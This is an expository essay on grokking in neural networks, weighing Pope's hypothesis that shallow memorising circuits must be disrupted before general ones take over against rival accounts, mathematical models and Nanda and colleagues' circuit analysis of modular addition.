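# Must neural networks unlearn shallow heuristics before general algorithms can form?

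## The claim, and what would count as evidence for it

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right outputs for a set of examples. The network can do this by storing the answers one by one or by computing the rule that produced them, but only the rule helps with inputs outside the training set. In some small networks, the stored answers come first and the rule appears much later. One hypothesis is that the stored answers obstruct the rule, so something must break them up before the rule can replace them.

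### Addition modulo 97

Addition modulo a prime wraps around like the hours on a clock. With the prime 97, you add two numbers between 0 and 96 and subtract 97 if the total is 97 or more, so 3 + 5 = 8 but 60 + 50 = 13. The full table has 97 × 97 = 9,409 entries. An experimenter might train a network on a random half of them, 4,704 sums, and hold back the rest as a test. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on this table and others. Their networks received each number as a separate symbol, so nothing in the input revealed that 13 comes after 12.

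For each sum, the network assigns a probability to each of the 97 possible answers. The loss is the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, averaged over the training sums, so it approaches zero only as that probability approaches 1 for every sum. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. Each step computes the slope g of the loss with respect to each weight w and replaces w by w − ηg, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. Much of the later dispute depends on the fact that a sum contributes almost nothing to the slope once its right answer has a probability near 1.

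Full-batch updates compute the slope on the whole training set at every step. Most training instead uses stochastic updates, which compute it on a random subset of the data, called a minibatch, and this adds noise to the direction of the step. With minibatches of 512, any one of the 4,704 sums appears in about one step in nine. Training can also include weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step regardless of the examples, so that w becomes (1 − ηλ)w − ηg, where λ is the strength of the decay. This holds down the weight norm, the overall size of the weights (usually the square root of the sum of their squares). With a learning rate of 0.001 and a λ of 1, the values in most of the experiments by Power and colleagues, a weight that the examples don't otherwise change loses half its size in about 700 steps.

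A circuit is a set of weights that together carry out one identifiable computation. The idea comes from mechanistic interpretability, the effort to read computations out of trained networks, and Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025) recommend it as a way to understand what gradient descent does. A shallow circuit gets training examples right by storing answers, or by using a crude rule that fails on many unseen inputs. On the addition table, it could be a stored list of the 4,704 training sums, or a rule that adds but never subtracts 97, which is right for only 4,753 of the 9,409 entries. A general circuit computes the rule behind the data. For example, it might place the 97 numbers around a circle and add by rotating, which would also give the right answer for unseen entries. Memorisation means fitting the training examples one by one, with no improvement on unseen ones.

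### Delayed generalisation

The best-known run by Power and colleagues used division modulo 97, with half of the table for training. The network got nearly all the training entries right in fewer than 1,000 steps. At 100,000 steps it still got very few of the other half right, and it needed close to a million steps to learn those too. For a long stretch in between, the loss on the unseen entries went up. Power and colleagues used the name grokking for a sharp rise in accuracy on unseen examples long after the network has fitted the training examples. The delay is the number of steps between fitting the training examples and that rise. *Do machine learning models memorize or generalize?*, an introduction for general readers, describes the models as suddenly flipping from memorizing to generalizing.

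Not every network that memorises its training data goes on to generalise much later. Power and colleagues found that long delays were typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalise within their limit on training steps. With more data, accuracy on training and unseen entries rose closer together in time. When the training set held 25 to 30 per cent of a table for combining permutations of five objects, removing another one per cent of the data raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent. On some tables, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network memorised the training entries but never generalised, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table.

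It is unclear why the network changes at all after the first thousand steps. By then it answers the training examples correctly and the gradients are tiny, so minimising the loss should do little to reorganise it.

### Pope's hypothesis

Quintin Pope proposed an answer in *Hypothesis*, posted on the AI Alignment Forum on 8 February 2022. He argues that each training example pushes the network towards circuits that answer it correctly, so circuits that serve more examples get more pushes. He expects shallow circuits to form first because they are easier to form, but training holds them in place less firmly, and general circuits overtake them over time.

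Pope's worked example uses attention heads, which are components of a transformer with two jobs: one part picks out which input symbols matter, and the other determines what to put into the output when those symbols are present. His example uses letters, but two sums from the addition table can replace them. In the first arrangement, one head responds to "3, 5" and produces 8, while a second responds to "60, 50" and produces 13. In the second arrangement, a single head responds to either pair and produces the matching answer. Both arrangements fit these two sums, and both would fail on a third. But when the minibatch contains 3 + 5, gradient descent strengthens only the first of the two separate heads, whereas either sum strengthens the combined head. Pope also argues from catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose one task while it trains on another. In a training set of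 4,704 sums, 4,703 tend to wear down a head that stores a single answer, and only one strengthens it. Two sums would strengthen the combined head, and all of them would strengthen a circuit for addition itself.

A toy calculation, cruder than anything in the post, shows how much the general circuit's advantage depends on decay and noise. Suppose a circuit gains strength r per pass for each example it serves, and loses a fraction d of its strength per pass to decay and noise. A circuit that serves n examples settles at strength nr/d, where gain equals loss. A circuit for the whole table serves thousands of examples, so it ends up thousands of times stronger than a stored answer, which serves one. If d is zero, both keep growing and the stored answer never goes away. In a real network r is not constant, which helps the general circuit further. Once that circuit answers a sum with near certainty,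 the gradient for that sum vanishes, so the stored answer stops gaining strength but continues to decay. A force that degrades every circuit alike can therefore still favour the general one. Pope suggested that weight decay and random noise, which had both helped in the optimiser comparison by Power and colleagues, worked in this way.

Pope's argument has a gap, which he partly acknowledges. He measures a circuit's generality by how many training examples it gets right, not by its chance of success on unseen ones. His combined head is more general than the two separate heads by that measure, but it is still shallow in the sense defined above. The pressure to handle many examples therefore explains why circuits should merge, but not why the merged circuit should perform addition rather than store one enormous list. To fill the gap, Pope proposes that at some point a single circuit can absorb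 more correct answers only by modelling the process that generated them. This extra assumption is plausible for addition, where a compact rule covers the whole table.

Pope also thought the merging would be gradual, with the network first forming circuits that are each right over part of the table and later combining them. On the addition table, one circuit might add and leave the total alone, another might add and subtract 97, and a third might learn when each applies. (His own example used multiplication, with a different multiple of the prime to subtract in each region.) One weakness of this illustration is that the partial rules depend on the size of the numbers, but the networks saw only arbitrary symbols, so they would have to work out an ordering before they could use either rule. Pope took spikes in the training loss as traces of such mergers, though he was unsure why a merger should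 make the loss jump.

More recent work has taken up related ideas. In *Shared Gradient Discovery and Superposition*, Mircea, Sadrtdinov and colleagues propose that large language models generalise because shared gradients lead to shared solutions, which resembles the argument from repeated pushes. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* reports that a small penalty favouring sparse or low-rank weights can induce grokking, as weight decay can, provided a solution with that property generalises on the task.

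He put the claim most strongly in a comment under the post, where he wrote that grokking needs "some mechanism to disrupt the shallow patterns" so that general ones can take their place. He listed weight decay, other regularisation (pressure towards weights with some preferred property) and the randomness of stochastic updates as possible mechanisms. In the same comment he conceded that grokking still happens with full-batch updates and no regularisation, though much reduced. He suspected that steps of slightly the wrong size for each weight acted as a very weak source of noise, and that perfectly tuned steps might prevent grokking altogether. But no real training run has perfect step sizes, so if any imperfection counts as disruption, no experiment can remove it. The hypothesis is testable only with a measure of how much disruption there was and what it did to the shallow circuit.

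Pope stated that he had not confirmed these ideas by experiment. Two weeks later, Hebbar (2022) asked in *Favorite / most obscure research on understanding DNNs?* for little-known work on deep networks. Pope offered the post and added that he was not certain it was correct.

### Metal grains and the barrier

One commenter compared the network to a piece of metal. Many metals consist of small crystal grains that would reach a lower energy if they merged into one large crystal, but they don't merge, even over geological time. An atom needs a certain amount of energy, the activation energy, to leave its grain, and the rate of grain growth falls exponentially as that amount rises. The commenter argued that a shallow circuit is in a similar position because it currently produces right answers, so taking it apart lowers accuracy before anything better has formed.

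Pope replied that a large network can probably avoid getting stuck. With so many weights, the slope of the loss will rarely be zero in every direction, and some direction will almost always weaken the shallow circuit and strengthen the general one without meaningfully raising the loss. The commenter, who was thinking of chip design, doubted this. They argued that training makes weights depend on one another, and that in a memory chip, changing any single connection makes the chip worse, even where a coordinated change to many connections would improve it. The commenter also couldn't see how small steps could turn one multiplication circuit into a quite different one without passing through something that works less well than either.

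Pope replied that the network's output could be a times the old algorithm plus (1 − a) times the new one, with a sliding from 1 to 0. This works for the addition table if the network's scores for the 97 answers are such a mixture. The loss is a convex function of those scores, so it never exceeds the higher of its two end values along the way, and the network meets no barrier. But the commenter reasonably objected that this covers the change from "old plus new" to "new" and leaves out the change from "old" to "old plus new". Pope had already granted that two complete algorithms were unlikely to form side by side by chance. Whether real networks face a barrier is a question for mathematical models. The exchange did separate the formation of a general circuit from its rise to control of the output, which the word "replace" runs together.

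### Shah's rival account

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, had already suggested a different explanation in his newsletter. He thought a memorising function was complicated and hard to represent, so gradient descent never quite perfects it and might leave the right answer with a probability of 0.95. The correct function is simpler, so training can easily raise that probability to 0.99, which slightly lowers the loss, from about 0.05 to 0.01 per example. On this account, after memorising, the network drifts more or less at random until it comes near the correct function. The probability it gives the right answers then rises quickly, and it stays at that solution. It does not pass through a stage of partly general circuits.

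Pope objected that memorisation is easy for a network, which needs only a detector for each input with an answer attached. Shah replied that storing answers this way still takes many weights, and that only one training example reinforces each answer, so the network's confidence in it might stall short of certainty. He pointed out that if the stored answers had reached a probability of 1, the gradients would be zero and, weight decay aside, training would stop changing the weights.

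They also disagreed about speed. Charts of grokking usually have a logarithmic time axis, which makes a slow rise look sudden. On Pope's reading of the division chart, accuracy on unseen entries rose from about step 30,000 to about step 800,000, which is roughly three quarters of the run. He argued that a network that had stumbled on a complete solution should have switched faster. Shah replied that memorisation leaves the slopes so small that no switch can be quick. He proposed testing this by raising the learning rate once grokking had begun. Trials in the thread gave mixed results, which he counted against his own account. In a replication of the grokking experiment, the loss on unseen data began to fall near step 13,000, but the floor of the training loss did not drop until about step 23,000. Shah agreed that his account did not predict this.

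His most useful contribution was to limit how widely any of this applies. He thought it likely that in most networks shallow circuits do combine into general ones, which produces the smooth improvement seen in large models. He suggested that grokking belongs to unusual tasks such as modular arithmetic, where there may be only two solutions, a memorised list of answers and the general rule, with nothing useful in between. If he is right, an experiment on the addition table could show that the rule has to replace the list there and still be weak evidence about language models. Shah later dropped random wandering from his explanation and accepted that the general circuit develops smoothly, but he still held that there are no intermediate circuits and that memorisation produces less confident answers than the general circuit does.

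### Four claims and their tests

Pope's post and comments contain more than one claim. He wrote that part of a general circuit contributes a small fraction of each prediction from the start of training, so he did not think the shallow circuits must vanish before a general one can begin to form. His remark about disruption concerns which circuit ends up dominating the predictions. The idea that shallow circuits combine into general ones suggests that they are not just obstacles, since they become parts of the new circuit. He also allows that grokking still happens with almost no disruption, so the remaining claim may be about speed. The table separates these possibilities.

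| Claim | An observation that would support it | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict claim:** the shallow circuit must go before a general circuit can form at all | A network never forms a general circuit while an experimenter holds its memorising weights at full strength, and forms one once the experimenter releases them | A working general circuit turns up in a network whose memorising circuit is still at full strength |
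| **Takeover claim:** a general circuit can form beside the shallow one, but the shallow one must shrink before the general one governs answers on unseen inputs | The general circuit is already present while accuracy on unseen sums is near chance, and cutting out the memorising weights at that moment makes accuracy jump | Accuracy on unseen sums reaches 100 per cent while the memorising circuit stays as strong as before |
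| **Speed claim:** removing the shallow circuit shortens the delay but is not necessary | Networks generalise with or without the removal, and sooner with it | Removing the memorising weights leaves the delay unchanged |
| **Reuse claim:** the general circuit is built on parts of the shallow one, so removing those parts does harm | Deleting the memorising weights sets generalisation back further than deleting equally many other weights | The network generalises just as soon after the deletion, using weights that had no part in memorisation |

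The strict claim is the easiest to refute, because one clear counterexample is enough, but also the hardest to support. A network that has not generalised by the end of a run might have done so later. If Power and colleagues had stopped their division run at 100,000 steps, the limit for most of their other experiments, they would have recorded almost no generalisation. Holding the memorising weights fixed is also difficult, because the same weights may serve both the memorising and the generalising circuits. Label noise is a cleaner way to preserve memorisation. The experimenter adds deliberately wrong answers to the training set, which the network can fit only by memorising them, and checks whether it still gets unseen sums right.

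Accuracy curves alone cannot distinguish between the strict claim, the takeover claim, the speed claim and Shah's original account, because a long delay followed by success fits all four. Finding that stronger weight decay brings success sooner does not settle much either. Weight decay acts on every weight in the network, so it could be clearing away stored answers or helping the general circuit to form. To distinguish these possibilities, an experimenter has to measure the two circuits separately, or interfere with one and leave the other alone.

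Pope proposed scoring how much each neuron contributes to each answer and tracking those scores through training. As general circuits form, a small group of neurons should come to matter for many different answers. He also proposed deleting the few most influential neurons at successive points in training to see whether the damage grows. He recognised that either result would show that general circuits replace shallow ones, but not why. He thought that testing the cause would require finding a set of shallow circuits and a general circuit that give the same answers, then watching which of them gradient descent strengthens.

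## Mathematical models of a fast shallow solution and a slow general one

Pope's causal test requires a shallow circuit and a general circuit that give the same answers. In a trained network, nobody knows at the outset which weights belong to which circuit. A mathematical model avoids this problem because its builder decides which weights can only memorise and which can express the rule, then calculates how both change during training. The results are only as reliable as the builder's assumptions. The models below differ in what moves the network towards the general solution: the error that memorisation leaves behind, the smaller weights that the general solution needs, or a slow drift among solutions that all fit the training data.

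### Competition for the remaining error

In *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon*, Gning and Dohmatob (2026) study inputs with one of two labels, y = 1 or y = −1. Each input contains one true feature, εy, where ε is a small positive number, and d noise features drawn from a standard normal distribution. The true feature is faint because ε is small, but its sign always matches the label. Although the noise features carry no information about the label, they correlate with the labels by chance within a training set of n examples. Weights on the noise features can therefore fit the training examples, but this is memorisation because the chance correlations don't recur in new inputs.

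Their network multiplies the true feature by two weights, u and v, and adds the dot product of the noise features z and a vector of d weights, w. With θ = εuv, the output is θy + w·z. When θ = 1 and w = 0, the output equals the label on every input, including unseen ones. Training reduces half the mean squared error by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero.

If u and v start equal and there is no weight decay, the slopes of the loss give two equations:

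dw/dt = (1 − θ)a − Bw

dθ/dt = 2εθ(1 − θ − a·w)

Here a holds the chance correlation of each noise feature with the labels, and B holds the correlations of the noise features with one another. The bracket in the second equation is the error signal, which is the label times the remaining error, averaged over the training set. As the noise weights fit more of the labels, a·w rises, the error signal shrinks and the true feature grows more slowly. In this model, memorisation therefore obstructs the general solution by shrinking the error signal from which both learn.

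Because ε multiplies only the second equation, the noise weights settle while θ has barely moved. Setting dw/dt to zero gives w = (1 − θ)b, where b is the list of noise weights that fits the labels best without the true feature. Putting this back into the error signal leaves q(1 − θ), where q = 1 − a·b is the fraction of the variation in the labels that the noise cannot fit. When d is smaller than n, q is close to 1 − d/n. The true feature then follows

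dθ/dt = 2εqθ(1 − θ).

This is the logistic equation, which also describes a population growing towards a limit. θ rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off at 1, and the noise weights shrink in step because they equal (1 − θ)b. The memorised solution shrinks without a separate mechanism to remove it, because the true feature accounts for more and more of the labels and leaves less for the noise weights to fit.

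Gning and Dohmatob simulated a case with n = 400, d = 360, ε = 0.01, no weight decay and a target of 95 per cent accuracy on unseen inputs. The noise can fit all but a tenth of the variation in the labels, so the time scale 1/(2εq) is 1/(2 × 0.01 × 0.1) = 500. The norm of b is about √(d/(n − d)) = 3. On a new input, the useful term θy therefore competes with a random term whose standard deviation is 3(1 − θ). For the useful term to win 95 per cent of the time, θ must be 1.645 times that standard deviation, which gives θ/(1 − θ) = 4.93, or θ ≈ 0.83. Under logistic growth, the ratio θ/(1 − θ) increases by a factor of e (about 2.7) every 500 time units. If θ starts at 0.01, the ratio starts at 1/99, and the target takes 500 × ln(99 × 4.93), or about 3,100 time units. The same formulas give the values in between:

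| Time | True feature's share θ | Norm of the noise weights | Accuracy on unseen inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the noise weights settle | 0.01 | 2.97 | 50.1% |
| 1,200 | 0.10 | 2.70 | 51.5% |
| 2,300 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 63% |
| 3,100 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 95% |

The noise weights alone soon get about 99.9 per cent of the training examples right, so the accuracy curves look like grokking. These curves hide the growth of the true feature, which has already reached half its final size when accuracy on unseen inputs is only 63 per cent. The slowest combinations of noise weights take several hundred time units to settle, so the fast and slow phases overlap more than they do in the theory. In the simulations, the target still emerged close to the predicted time.

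The model also reproduces what Power and colleagues found when they added data. With 800 examples instead of 400, the noise weights can fit less than half of the variation in the labels. The formulas then give a delay of about 450 time units, and the noise weights alone classify only about 82 per cent of the training examples correctly, so training accuracy and accuracy on unseen inputs rise closer together.

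Weight decay hurts here because a faint feature requires large weights. At θ = 1, u² + v² equals 2/ε = 200, while the squared norm of the memorising weights is 9. Weight decay lowers the final value of θ from 1 to 1 − λ/(εq), so any λ above about 0.00017 keeps the network below 95 per cent, and at λ = 0.001 the feature disappears.

### When the noise can fit everything

If d exceeds n, the noise weights can fit every training label exactly. Without weight decay, q is then zero, the error signal disappears once the noise weights have settled, and θ stops close to where it began. Training on minibatches would not move θ further, because the error on every example is zero and so every minibatch's gradient is too. Gning and Dohmatob conclude that in this case the network stays at chance on unseen inputs, and that with weight decay the true feature fades.

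Their own Proposition 3 leaves room for an exception. It states that the network learns the feature if εq is greater than λ, and the q in this condition depends on λ. Weight decay holds the noise weights slightly below a perfect fit, which leaves a small error. For small λ, q is approximately λ‖b‖², where ‖b‖² is the squared norm of the noise weights that fit the labels exactly. With random noise features, ‖b‖² is close to n/(d − n). The condition εq > λ becomes ελn/(d − n) > λ, and λ cancels, leaving

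ε > d/n − 1.

Gning and Dohmatob do not state this result, which is derived here from their proposition and a standard formula for random matrices. Comparing weight norms confirms it. Among solutions that fit the training data exactly, the squared norm is 2θ/ε + (1 − θ)²‖b‖². Raising θ slightly from zero reduces it only if ε‖b‖² exceeds 1, which is the same condition. The approximation holds only if λ is small enough that the noise still fits the labels almost perfectly.

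With n = 400 and d = 440, the threshold is 0.1, so weight decay cannot make a feature of strength 0.01 grow. At ε = 0.2 the feature does grow, but θ settles at only 0.5 and accuracy on unseen inputs at about 62 per cent. As long as the decay strength λ is small and not zero, it affects how quickly the feature grows but not whether it grows, since the growth rate of θ is proportional to λ.

### Circuit efficiency

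*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) gives weight decay a more general role. A network's logits are its raw scores for the possible answers. Once a circuit gets every training example right, larger logits reduce the loss further by making the answers more confident, but they require larger weights, which weight decay opposes. Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large logits from a small weight norm. If two circuits both fit the training data, the network can keep the same logits and reduce its weight norm by strengthening the more efficient circuit and weakening the other.

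"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" derives grokking from three conditions: one circuit generalises while another memorises, the general circuit is more efficient, and the general circuit develops more slowly. It tests whether these conditions are enough with a simulation of two fixed lookup tables. Both tables give the right answers on the training data, but the memorising table is confidently wrong on other data. Training adjusts only the strength of each table, and the general table starts with a much smaller growth rate. When the general table needed half as much weight norm as the memorising table, it began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising table. When it needed twice as much, it never grew. When both tables could grow equally fast, generalisation was not delayed.

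Whether the memorising table disappears depends on how outputs scale with weights. In a simple network with κ layers, doubling every weight multiplies the output by 2^κ. Varma and colleagues prove that if κ is 2 or more, total loss is lowest when the most efficient circuit has all the strength, while for κ below 2 every circuit keeps some. Their simulation used κ = 1.2 and a memorising table that needed twice the weight norm of the general one to produce the same output. For these values, the theorem makes the general table eight times as strong as the memorising one. The memorising table therefore survives, but the general table still determines the answers on unseen inputs.

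They next consider the size of the training set. A general circuit already gives the right answer for an extra example, so the weight norm it needs should not change, but a memorising circuit has to store the example and so should need a larger norm. The memorising circuit should therefore need a smaller norm than the general one on very small training sets and a larger norm on large sets, with the two equal at a critical dataset size. Weight decay has to be present, but its exact strength should not change this critical size.

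The condition derived above for Gning and Dohmatob's model has the same form. The penalty for memorising with noise features is n/(d − n), which rises with n, while the penalty for using the true feature depends only on ε. Solving ε = d/n − 1 for n gives a critical size of d/(1 + ε), which does not depend on λ. With 440 noise features and ε = 0.2, this size is about 367 examples.

Varma and colleagues tested their predictions on one-layer transformers trained to add modulo 113, a task with 12,769 possible input pairs. They measured the weight norm needed for memorising by training networks on random answers, which leave no rule to find. They measured the weight norm needed for the general circuit by training networks on large fractions of the pairs and keeping those whose logits came almost entirely from a known trigonometric method of adding. For logits of a given size, the weight norm needed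 grew with the training set for memorising but not for the trigonometric method.

Varma and colleagues also predicted that a network could lose its ability to generalize, which they call ungrokking. They trained networks on the whole table of sums, then continued training on small subsets of it. On small enough subsets, the networks kept perfect training accuracy but lost nearly all their accuracy on the other sums. Accuracy fell sharply below a certain subset size, which was almost the same for every strength of weight decay. The strength of weight decay also made no difference to that size on most of the other arithmetic and permutation tasks they tried.

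This result is some evidence against the idea that shallow circuits are a special kind of obstacle. The new examples were a subset of the old ones, and the general circuit produced the correct answer to all of them. Training still weakened it, because memorising so few sums was more efficient. In this setting, the more efficient circuit displaces the less efficient one, regardless of which one generalises.

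Near the critical size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient, and a network might generalise only partly, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. They trained 200 networks on sets of 1,500 to 2,050 sums, and at least six ended with middling accuracy on unseen sums, one of them at 83 per cent. Others stayed at a middling level for millions of passes through the data before they generalised fully. This is weaker support than the ungrokking result, because the theory allowed partial generalisation but did not require it, and the researchers chose the range of sizes in the hope that random variation would make the two circuits similarly efficient in some networks.

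The critical size also depends on the network's starting weights. One network that started from random weights reached about 70 per cent accuracy on unseen sums with roughly 2,000 training sums. Networks that had already learned the whole table kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If the two solutions' relative efficiency alone decided the outcome, the starting weights should not matter. Varma and colleagues concede that the concept of a critical size is oversimplified, because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits the network finds.

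They call the reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, since other researchers have seen grokking without it, though grokking is then slower and often harder to produce. They suspect that gradient descent itself has a similar effect and that the two add up. Gning and Dohmatob's case with 360 noise features suggests a different answer. The general solution there is much less efficient than memorisation, with a squared norm of 200 against 9. The network still learns it without weight decay because memorisation leaves a tenth of the variation unexplained.

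### Drift among solutions that fit the data

A network with more weights than its training data can determine has many weight settings with zero training loss, and these often form a continuous surface. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, prove how gradient flow behaves on such a surface when the weight decay strength, λ, is very small. At first the weights move almost as they would without weight decay, until they reach a point on the surface. The loss gradient there is zero, so only weight decay still moves the weights. It pulls them towards zero, but any movement off the surface raises the loss, and the loss gradient then pushes them strongly back. The weights therefore slide slowly along the surface towards a smaller norm, and this movement becomes noticeable after a time of about 1/λ.

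A network with two weights can show this. Suppose its only training example requires w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, so the zero-loss settings form a line. Starting from (5, 5), gradient flow first moves the weights to the nearest point on the line, (3, 1). Weight decay then slides them along the line towards (1, 2), the point closest to zero. With λ = 0.001, the remaining distance halves about every 700 time units. During this slide, the network's answer to the training example stays almost exactly right, while its answers to other inputs change.

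The theorem describes only the path of the weights. Boursier and colleagues point out that it does not guarantee better answers on unseen inputs, which also requires the small-norm solution to be the general one. The theorem assumes that the surface is smooth and that the weights would stay bounded without weight decay. The second assumption fails for tasks like the addition table once the network gets every training example right, because the loss can then always fall further as the weights grow.

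In one experiment, a network had to fill in a 20 × 20 table of numbers from half of its entries. The full table had rank 3, meaning it was the sum of three simple patterns. The network could use up to ten. By about time 1, it fitted the known entries using many patterns at high strength, but it predicted the missing entries badly. From about time 100, all but three patterns began to fade. By time 10,000, the remaining three together matched the true table.

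Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, explain why the improvement can be sudden. They consider networks whose starting weights are larger than normal by a factor α. These weights amplify small changes, so the network can fit its training examples while its features stay almost as they were at random initialisation. Researchers call this lazy training, as opposed to rich training, in which the features change. Weight decay of strength λ shrinks the weights in proportion to e^(−λt), so they reach normal size at time (ln α)/λ. The amplification is then gone, and the network has to change its features to keep fitting the data. Lyu and colleagues prove that, for very large α, this switch is very short compared with the time before it.

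One test of the idea used a 97 × 97 multiplication table, with 5 per cent of the entries for training. The theory predicts that the early solution memorises the known entries and puts zero everywhere else, while the small-norm solution uses the fact that every row of the table is a multiple of a single row. The network fitted the known entries in about ten steps, but its error on the others fell only after about a million steps.

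A solution with a small norm does not always generalise. Lyu and colleagues studied another network, which first finds a solution that spreads its weight over many features and later one that relies on few. When only 3 of 100,000 features determined the label, the network memorised first and generalised later. When many features each contributed a little, accuracy on unseen inputs started at 100 per cent and later fell to nearly 50 per cent, a change they call misgrokking. Weight decay therefore removes shallow solutions only when they have the larger norm.

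*The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) and *Grokking through the Lens of Minimum-Norm Interpolation* (2026) also treat grokking as a search for the smallest weights that fit the training data.

### The barrier between solutions

These results bear on the metal-grain objection, which holds that taking a shallow circuit apart must lower accuracy before anything better has formed. Accuracy need not fall if the zero-loss solutions form a connected surface. The two-weight network moves from (3, 1) to (1, 2) without a noticeable rise in loss. In another experiment by Boursier and colleagues, a network had 300 weights and only 10 training points, which leaves about 290 independent directions in which the weights can move without changing the network's answers on those points.

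When d is smaller than n, Gning and Dohmatob's network also has no barrier. Once the noise weights settle, its training loss is q(1 − θ)²/2, which falls steadily as the true feature grows.

The objection still applies in another form. The theorem by Boursier and colleagues covers only the connected piece of the surface that training first reaches, and the slide can end at any point where every small movement along the surface increases the norm. A better solution might lie on another piece, or beyond a ridge of larger norm. The model of circuit efficiency contains such a ridge when κ is greater than 2, although Varma and colleagues do not discuss it. Suppose κ = 4 and the combined strength is fixed at 1, which, as before, the general circuit alone reaches with a weight norm of 1 and the shallow circuit alone with a norm of 2. If x is the general circuit's share of the strength, the squared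 weight norm is √x + 4√(1 − x). This rises from 4 to about 4.12 at x = 1/17 before it falls to 1. A general circuit that starts below that share will shrink, even though it would need a much smaller norm if it took over completely. The simulation by Varma and colleagues used κ = 1.2, for which there is no ridge.

Two papers also appear to contradict each other about weight decay. Boursier and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, grokking cannot occur without it in regression, where the network learns to output numbers under a squared loss. Gning and Dohmatob use a squared loss and get a long delay without weight decay. The papers differ in what counts as fitting the training data. At zero loss, the weights stop changing unless there is weight decay. But noise weights that get 99.9 per cent of the labels right can still leave a mean squared error of 0.1, which is enough to drive learning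 of the true feature.

### Support for the four claims

The strict claim is closest to true in Gning and Dohmatob's model when d is greater than n and there is no weight decay. The true feature cannot grow there until something weakens the noise weights. Gning and Dohmatob do not calculate the effect of erasing the noise weights and letting them recover, but it follows from their equations. The error signal returns during each recovery and, with 440 noise features, 400 examples and ε = 0.01, raises a small θ by about 22 per cent. Around thirty erasures would bring accuracy on unseen inputs to 95 per cent. But the true feature is blocked only if memorisation reduces every error to exactly zero. With the logarithmic loss used for the addition table, the errors never reach zero, so some signal always remains.

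With fewer noise features than examples, the same model contradicts the strict claim and supports the takeover claim. The true feature grows from the start, while the noise weights are still near full strength. Freezing those weights at their early values would stop θ from rising above about 0.11 and keep accuracy on unseen inputs near 51 per cent. Setting them to zero would raise accuracy to 100 per cent at once, however small θ was. Circuit efficiency also supports the takeover claim, provided weight decay or some similar pressure is present. In both models, however, the shallow solution shrinks because the general one grows, which reverses the order of events in Pope's remark about disruption. Drift along the zero-loss surface fits his remark better, since weight decay has to act before anything changes.

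How much removing the shallow circuit speeds up learning depends on whether the removal lasts. In the case with 360 noise features, erasing the noise weights once early on would save only about 90 of the 3,100 time units, because they grow back quickly. Holding them at zero would make θ grow about ten times as fast at first. Stronger weight decay shortens the delay in the models of drift but lengthens it in this one, so changing weight decay is a poor substitute for removing the shallow circuit.

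Most of these models cannot test the reuse claim because their shallow and general solutions have separate weights from the beginning. The exception is the 20 × 20 table, where the three surviving patterns come from the solution that first fitted the known entries, so erasing that solution would also erase the beginnings of the general one.

The models are also weakest on the most ambitious part of the strict claim, which concerns whether a general circuit can form at all. Gning and Dohmatob supply the true feature as an input, and the simulation by Varma and colleagues contains a finished general table before training begins. By contrast, a transformer learning addition modulo 97 starts with arbitrary symbols and has to build its method of adding while it memorises.

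## What happens inside small networks during training

Researchers can find out when a transformer begins to build a rule for addition by working out the method the finished network uses, then checking weights saved earlier in training for signs of it. Accuracy curves do not show when this begins.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, did this for a one-layer transformer that adds modulo 113. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums, with weight decay and full-batch updates. The finished network adds by rotating around a circle. At frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. Its later layers combine the two inputs with the school identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching identity for sines. The score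 for a possible answer c is then

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

A single frequency hardly separates the right answer from the rest, because two wrong answers always score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 16 places away on either side, score about 2.6.

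Nanda and colleagues checked this account by deleting parts of the computation. When they kept only the waves at the five frequencies in the network's scores, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been making the predictions slightly worse. When they instead removed the cosine and sine directions for those frequencies from the last hidden layer, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 from guessing evenly among 113 answers.

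### Restricted and excluded loss

For each possible answer, the network's scores form a table with one entry for every pair of inputs. Any such table is a sum of waves, much as a sound is a sum of pure tones. Restricted loss is the loss calculated from the scores when only a constant and the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies are kept. When restricted loss falls, the general circuit's part of the output has become more accurate on its own.

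Excluded loss does the opposite, removing the key frequencies, keeping the other waves, and measuring the loss on the training sums only. A stored answer changes one entry in the table, and that change is spread evenly over all 12,769 waves, so deleting a few dozen of them hardly affects it. Excluded loss therefore falls as the network memorises. It rises when the network starts to depend on the key frequencies even for sums it had stored.

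Nanda and colleagues used the two measures to divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Steps | Loss on training sums | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

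The ordinary loss curves were flat during the 8,000 steps of circuit formation. In the last phase, cleanup, the general circuit already existed and the memorising parts of the weights shrank away, which Nanda and colleagues attribute to weight decay. Accuracy on unseen sums jumped during this phase.

### Two circuits at once

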